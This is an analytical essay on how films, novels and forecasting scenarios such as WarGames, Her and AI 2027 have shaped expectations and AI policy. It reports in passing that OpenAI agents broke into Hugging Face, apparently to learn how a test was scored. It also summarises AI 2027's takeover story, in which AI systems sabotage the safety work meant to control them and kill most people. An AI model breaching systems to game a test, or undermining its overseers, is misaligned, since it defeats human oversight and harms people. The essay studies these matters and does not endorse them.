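The first effect is very large (about 1.2 standard deviations), and it lasted. But one of the questions was whether students could name chores that a robot might do for an old person, and they had just watched a 90-minute film in which a robot does such chores. The effect on willingness was only about 0.2 standard deviations. With so few students, the true difference straight after the film could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.7, so the experiment does not rule out an effect on willingness.

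Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of robots. Students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better into their own lives, and those who felt this were more willing to use robots. The experiment randomised only which film students saw, so the later links are correlations. The researchers also suggest that understanding a machine better may put some people off, which could partly cancel the benefit. A film about a murderous robot might have had quite different results. In an earlier experiment by two members of the team, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it.

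These experiments concern robots with bodies and predate ChatGPT, so they offer little guidance on whether *Her* changes what viewers expect from a chatbot, especially viewers who already use one.

Generative AI can now also write the fiction and tailor it to each reader. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a tool that has people write an imagined episode with an AI system, to make a distant policy risk feel personal. When the risk felt one standard deviation closer, attitudes differed by 0.62 on a question about satellites and by 0.41 on one about science funding. The difference may be smaller for science funding because people already had firmer opinions about it. The tool also changed the attitudes of people who disliked AI. Many opinions about the social effects of AI are still unsettled, and if the same holds there, a personal story could make a risk feel closer even though it is no more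 likely.

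## How stories and scenarios changed public expectations and decisions

It is much harder to tell how a film affected American policy than how it affected students, because psychologists can choose at random which students watch it. A good case for influence needs evidence that somebody with power encountered the story, that a decision followed, and that the decision would otherwise have been different. Minutes and memoirs can often establish that a president such as Ronald Reagan saw a film, but they seldom establish what he would have done without it.

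### Two presidents at the cinema

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer by mistake and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it at Camp David on its opening weekend in June 1983. According to MEL Magazine, at a White House meeting on 8 June he told officials and members of Congress the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. Vessey came back a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". According to an extract from Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Reagan's question led to fifteen months of memos and working groups, and then to a directive on computer security, which he signed on 17 September 1984.

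The case is well documented for this subject. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls it one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. But most articles about it rely on Kaplan, so they amount to one source. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens by citing advances in microelectronics as its reason. This is only weak evidence against Kaplan's account, since a president would be unlikely to cite a film in a confidential order.

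According to BRG's *Nervous System*, the film's screenwriters consulted the computer scientist Willis Ware, who assured them that the risk was real. Ware had been writing about it since 1967, and FindLaw adds that American intelligence agencies were already exploiting similar weaknesses in Russia and China. Specialists therefore already knew about the risk, but the screenwriters brought it to the attention of a president who had not read Ware's papers. The government would probably have acted eventually without the film, because people inside it already knew about the risk.

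Reagan's officials also took up only part of the story in *WarGames*. Their directive dealt with the break-in, but not with the computer, an AI that cannot tell a game from a war. The directive gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting civilian government computers, an arrangement that nothing in the film had suggested. Congress cut back that role in 1987. The film helps to explain the directive's timing, but explains much less of its content.

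The evidence that a film influenced President Joe Biden is thinner. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI, Fortune (2023) reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, he saw plenty more to worry about. Two days later, another Fortune article (2023) said the film had helped inspire the order.

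Reed's remark does not support the stronger claim, since it implies that Biden was worried before he saw the film. Scientists, including a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, had also been briefing him on AI. The timing weakens the claim too. The film reached American cinemas on 12 July 2023, and nine days later the White House announced that it was already developing an order. By then officials had obtained promises from AI companies on safety testing and watermarking, both of which appeared in the order. The film may have added to Biden's sense of urgency, but there is no sign that it changed the order's contents.

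### Founders and their favourite books

Technology companies acknowledge the influence of fiction more openly than governments do. When OpenAI introduced a talking version of ChatGPT in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her", the title of a film in which Scarlett Johansson voiced an AI called Samantha. Johansson complained that one of the assistant's voices sounded eerily like her own, and OpenAI withdrew it. Amazon's engineers said they modelled the Echo speaker on the computer in *Star Trek*. Elon Musk's company xAI took the name of its chatbot, Grok, from a Heinlein novel and said it had modelled the product on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the often inaccurate guidebook in Douglas Adams's novel of the same name.

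These statements are good evidence of what the companies wanted customers to think of, but weaker evidence of what they would have built anyway. Engineers with a fluent language model and good speech software could have thought of combining them without *Her*, though the film may have influenced how the assistant sounded.

The historian Jill Lepore thinks technology leaders have borrowed heavily from science fiction and misunderstood it. Her 2026 book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, describes a long-standing fantasy, now partly being built, in which machines owned by corporations govern people without their consent. In the Scientific American interview *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she takes up Ted Chiang's argument about a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible kills everyone who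 gets in its way. Chiang argued that modern corporations already pursue one goal without remorse or pity, so on this reading the executives who fear the machine are behaving like it.

Chiang's comparison explains well why executives find such a machine easy to imagine. Lepore approvingly summarizes him as also seeing no particular reason to expect real machines to act this way, except that people who run such corporations program them. This view has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test was scored. Lepore can fairly hold OpenAI responsible, since it trained the agents and set the test, but a machine can evidently pursue a goal in ways that its makers did not program and would have forbidden.

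Lepore also complains that these men never read Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin or Chiang, and prefer libertarians of the 1950s such as Heinlein and Asimov. The label suits Heinlein better than Asimov, who was a lifelong liberal Democrat. Musk has also described himself as a utopian anarchist of the kind in Iain M. Banks's novels. Banks was a socialist, and the society he imagined has no money and is run mostly by benevolent machines. Musk has evidently read more widely than Lepore allows, but his admiration for Banks supports her other charge, that he adopts the technology in the books he reads while ignoring their politics.

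Ed Finn, who directs a centre at Arizona State University that commissions science fiction, reviews Lepore's book in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and largely agrees with it. He points to Altman's use of *Her* and to researchers' nervous jokes about Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He finds it hard to see how anyone could treat these films as something to aspire to without misreading them.

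A nervous joke about Skynet expresses little aspiration, though, and *Her* portrays Samantha too fondly to be a simple warning. Finn also finds it contradictory for companies to call AI extremely dangerous while insisting that they must build it quickly. A founder who expects a rival to build it regardless can consistently hold both views, although this argument serves the founder's interests very well. Finn and Lepore have good evidence that people in the industry like to talk about science fiction, but they are mostly guessing about whether better reading would have changed what the industry did.

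### A scenario from 2021

Written scenarios are easier to assess than films because their authors explain their aims. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had trained in philosophy, published a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote a short history of each year from 2022 to 2026, each following from the last, and tried to make it as realistic as he could.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his post, then lists his errors. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-made propaganda that did not materialise. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, later worked with Kokotajlo, so his praise is not independent. Still, Kokotajlo did foresee $100 million training runs and models that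 reason step by step before they answer, more than a year before ChatGPT.

A reader marked the claims for 2022 to 2024 one by one in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The published totals for the middle columns are 8 and 6, which do not match the yearly figures.) Leaving out ambiguous claims, as Karnofsky did with the three novelists, gives Kokotajlo a score of 19 out of 26, or 73%. Clarke's was 47%, but Clarke was predicting at least 30 years ahead and Kokotajlo at most three and a half. The marks are also rough because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo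 on a sequel.

Kokotajlo's error about propaganda is the most instructive one for this subject. He correctly predicted that language models would be able to write persuasive political text, but he misjudged how much propaganda people would make with them, or how much difference it would make. The experts who worried about the 2024 elections made the same mistake.

### How AI 2027 came about

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after his post appeared. He left in 2024, after a public quarrel with the company, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo's co-authors included Lifland, who had the best record of any forecaster in a competition run by the RAND research organisation. Thomas Larsen had done research on AI safety and founded a policy group, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student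 at Harvard. Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. None of the five was a professional economist or sociologist, but the more than 100 people who commented included dozens of specialists in AI governance.

The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments. Some of the numbers came from separate forecasts. In an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explains that the forecast of computing power came early and went more or less directly into the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate research came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning, because moving the plot by a year would have meant rewriting most of the story.

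The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose AI systems become good enough at programming to speed up its research. China steals the leading model early in 2027. Over that year the systems take over the research and become far more capable than any person, while employees find signs that the systems are sabotaging the work meant to keep them obedient. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on, and by 2030 the machines control almost everything and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other the company slows down for a few months and keeps control of its systems, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

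Lifland describes an awkward choice that faces anyone who writes such a scenario. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The likeliest thing in any given month is that nothing does, so an author who always picks the likeliest event will write three uneventful years. But the chance of 36 uneventful months in a row is

0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.33

so two times out of three there would be at least one shock. A realistic story therefore has to include some events that are individually improbable, and critics can then pick on each of them. The authors gave only about 10–20% to the particular goals that their fictional AI develops. Lifland also puts the chance that a misaligned AI (one with aims its makers did not intend) would kill everybody at less than 50%, so the ending that drew most attention is not one he considers likely even if the machines take over.

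### Who read it, and what they did about it

The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to the scenario's website within a few weeks. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, recommended the scenario, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Lifland says the attention was above his median expectation, perhaps at the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible.

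The scenario clearly reached people with power, but its effect on their decisions is uncertain. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy in the months after Vance read the scenario, was about winning a race and removing obstacles to American developers. A reader can take the idea of a race with China from *AI 2027* and ignore where that race leads. The Senate hearing is better evidence of influence, since committees choose their witnesses, but Kokotajlo was already well known for his quarrel with OpenAI.

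The title *AI 2027* also misled people. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows that Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence had already moved from 2027 to 2028 when the scenario was published. He kept the earlier date in the story because 2027 was still the single most likely year. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. If the chance is 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028 and 10% for each of the next three years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total does not pass 50% until 2030. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning events have about a one in five chance of moving that fast. He subtitled his own post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", which would have been a more accurate title for the scenario.

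Some journalists also attributed Lifland's forecasts to Kokotajlo, although the label beside the graphs named Lifland. When Kokotajlo moved his median forecast later, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* presented the revision as a delay to a scheduled event. Lifland was pleased that many readers now took rapid progress seriously, but disappointed that so few wrote good alternative scenarios, which the project had aimed to encourage.

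### The argument over the model

The most thorough technical criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* examines the assumptions in the roughly 300 lines of code that produced the forecast of when AI would automate programming. One of titotal's main targets was a curve for METR's time horizons in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, then all the doublings that will ever happen take

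*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = *T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI can therefore handle tasks of unlimited length in five years. A system that can manage only four-second tasks today gets there as soon as one that can manage one-hour tasks, provided that their first doublings take equally long. The date is very sensitive to the assumed 10%, since the wait is ten years at 5% and three years and four months at 15%. There were too few data points at the time to tell which figure was right.

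An AI that could do any project a person could do, however long, would have no finite time horizon on METR's scale, so if such a system is ever built, the curve must go to infinity at some point. This supports only the curve's shape, not the predicted date, which depends on a number that nobody had measured. Lifland agrees that changing this number can affect the result a great deal.

He accepted several of titotal's points and changed the model, and he credits another critic, Peter Johnson, with finding some of the problems first. He rejected titotal's doubts about whether such forecasts are worth making, and argued that the critique's overall tone was too dismissive. Both had a point, because publishing the code let a stranger find errors that nobody could have found in a hunch, but it also made the story look more precise than the code justified. Few of the story's million visitors have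 probably read the appendices.

In *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced their old model with one that forecast the full automation of programming about three to five years later than the old one did.

### How its claims have fared

Kokotajlo and Lifland filled *AI 2027* with dates and quantities so that people could check it. In February 2026, they checked it themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated that the quantities they had predicted were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year in the story would take about 18 months in reality. They judged that most of the descriptive claims were on schedule.

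| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Taking the 15 quantities individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead. This was a reasonable choice, and it gave them a lower score. They also acknowledged that some predictions were easy to get right, such as a description of how companies train models that was already true when they wrote it. One result is ambiguous because progress in time horizons was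 at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model but 66% of the pace on the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

Like Kurzweil, they could hardly be neutral judges. When readers at Second Thoughts debated an outside assessment, one of the authors explained that a very low score for AI's contribution to research came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point. Outsiders have trouble telling how much has changed when a forecaster revises the baseline as well as the forecast.

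The forecasters also kept revising their dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected AI systems that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027.

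The factor of 1.7 is uncertain. It comes from taking 80% of a twofold speed-up on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7), but METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3, which would give a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. Even so, the change of direction is remarkable. As recently as August, the team's fastest forecast had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. Their improved model had badly underestimated the acceleration, whereas most critics had worried about an error in the opposite direction, and the story had been more accurate than the model.

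METR's report also changed the minds of people who had no connection with the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026) collects their new forecasts and many sceptics' replies in *Quickly, There's No Time*. At least among people who follow AI closely, a measurement shifted expectations that month more sharply than any story had.

Almost all the graded predictions in *AI 2027* concern the technology and the companies that make it. *AI 2027* describes turmoil in the job market for junior programmers in late 2026, which fits the American payroll data but is too vague to score. Its largest claims about society, such as an economy run by robots and a government that no longer governs, are set in 2028 or later.

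The project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. If they do, the forecasts in *AI 2027* will prove inaccurate, which the project's team would welcome.

### A memo from 2028

On 22 February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the essay, AI replaces office workers on a huge scale, they stop spending, American unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index falls by 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026).

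The next day the Dow Jones index dropped by about 800 points, or less than 2%, according to Fintool's *A Viral Substack Post Is Tanking the Stock Market* (2026), an article written by a software agent. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the essay the primary reason for the selling, and noted that Citrini had clearly said it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

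That Citrini's viral essay partly caused the fall in share prices is about as much as the evidence supports. A columnist at TheStreet Pro noted that the financial press had spent most of the day blaming President Trump's attempts to save his tariffs, but thought that fear of AI did more of the damage. Share prices had also been falling on news about AI for weeks. Commentators have to explain every fall the same day, and a viral essay is a more interesting explanation than most. A better test would compare the share prices of companies that Citrini named with those of similar companies it left out, minute by minute as the essay spread, because tariffs should affect both groups similarly.

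If the essay did move prices, it was an unusual reflexive forecast because nobody had to believe it. A trader who thought the story was nonsense but expected others to sell would still have had reason to sell first. According to GMT8 Press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026), a report from an obscure site, Citrini's founder said he would never have given the essay away for free if he had known what it could do.

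The one-day market fall brought share prices slightly closer to those in the story, but it did not put office workers out of a job. Fortune (2026) quoted warnings that panics over unverified stories could eventually slow economic growth, but that would take many such days. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal of the story within the week. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed had expected unemployment of only about 6% even if AI progressed rapidly. Their forecasts took eight hours' work each, and no market is known to have moved because of them.

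### The view that institutions set the pace

Citrini's story and *AI 2027* both assume that AI will quickly take over any job it can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, disputed that in an essay called "AI as Normal Technology", which came out in the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean important in the way that electricity and the internet are. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. One of their examples is a program for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Such failures make hospitals cautious, and regulators more so. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic transformation to take decades, and much human work to consist of supervising AI.

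The AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 with a post, "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology". That November, members of both groups listed their points of agreement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They accepted that AI is a normal technology for now, but that a system able to do everything people can do would not be one if it arrived soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about capability, a subject on which the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey disagreed little.

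They also disagree about what institutions do under pressure. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments create special zones where robots may build factories without the usual rules, because each fears that the other will do it first. This removes most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Governments have suspended ordinary rules in wartime, so the idea is not absurd. But the radiologists' story shows that, without that kind of pressure, ordinary rules about payment and insurance can hold back a technology for a decade.

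On 10 November 2026, the same day as the AI Futures Project's alarming update, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan published "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI's effects occur, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and on open-ended work. They urge governments to reform institutions and prepare society to withstand shocks.

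This position is stronger than the one of 2025 because it no longer depends on AI research being slow. An AI company can automate its own laboratory without asking an insurer or a regulator, but a law firm cannot automate its work for clients that way. METR's November estimate and the modest effects on employment so far are both consistent with this position. A sudden change in a heavily regulated field would be evidence against it, but there has not been one yet.

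### Commissioned fiction

Some institutions commission stories about the future. In 2019 the French defence ministry announced a "Red Team" of science fiction writers and illustrators, who worked with scientists and military officers until 2023 on scenarios about threats France might face between 2030 and 2060. The ministry published some of the scenarios and kept others secret. In one published scenario, citizens live inside personalised digital realities and can no longer agree on what is happening around them.

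Finn's centre at Arizona State University, founded in 2012, grew out of a complaint by the novelist Neal Stephenson that science fiction had become too gloomy to inspire engineers. Its first anthology paired writers with researchers to imagine ambitious projects that might work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and other large risks, has similar aims. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes the institute's competition for imagined worlds in which AI turned out well, and a related prize for television scripts. One winning script is a murder mystery set in a town where AI serves everyone equally. Emilia Javorsky of the institute argues that people need to imagine risks in order to reduce them, and good futures in order to steer towards them.

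That fits the Hungarian students' difficulty in describing a good future, but whether such programmes help is still unknown. No published study appears to have compared the decisions of officials who used commissioned stories with those of officials who did not. A ministry could test this by giving half of its planning teams the stories and the other half an ordinary briefing on the same subject, then asking outside judges to rate the plans without knowing which teams had received the stories. Outsiders can't make even the simpler check of counting how many threats in the French scenarios later appeared, because the scenarios are secret.

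The evidence that expectations change how people use AI is somewhat better. In an experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people who heard beforehand that a chatbot was manipulative treated it with more hostility, and its replies then became more hostile too. But the researchers supplied that description themselves, so the experiment does not show that films have the same effect.

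Fiction can also affect AI directly, because developers train language models on text that includes stories about AI. "Teaching Claude Why", which Anthropic published in May 2026, reports experiments on older versions of its model. Training on stories of AIs behaving well improved the model's conduct, as did training on documents about the company's principles. Training on cases resembling one test improved results on that test but not on separate audits. Finn concludes more broadly that stories about what AI might be shape what it becomes. Anthropic's result supports a narrower claim, because the company chose its stories carefully and trained on them deliberately, which is very different from including *The Terminator* in a vast amount of other text. The AI Futures Project, which has written in unusual detail about AIs that kill people, said in a 2025 post that it was not worried about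 causing what it describes. A developer could test whether such stories affect a model's behavior by training otherwise identical models with and without them.
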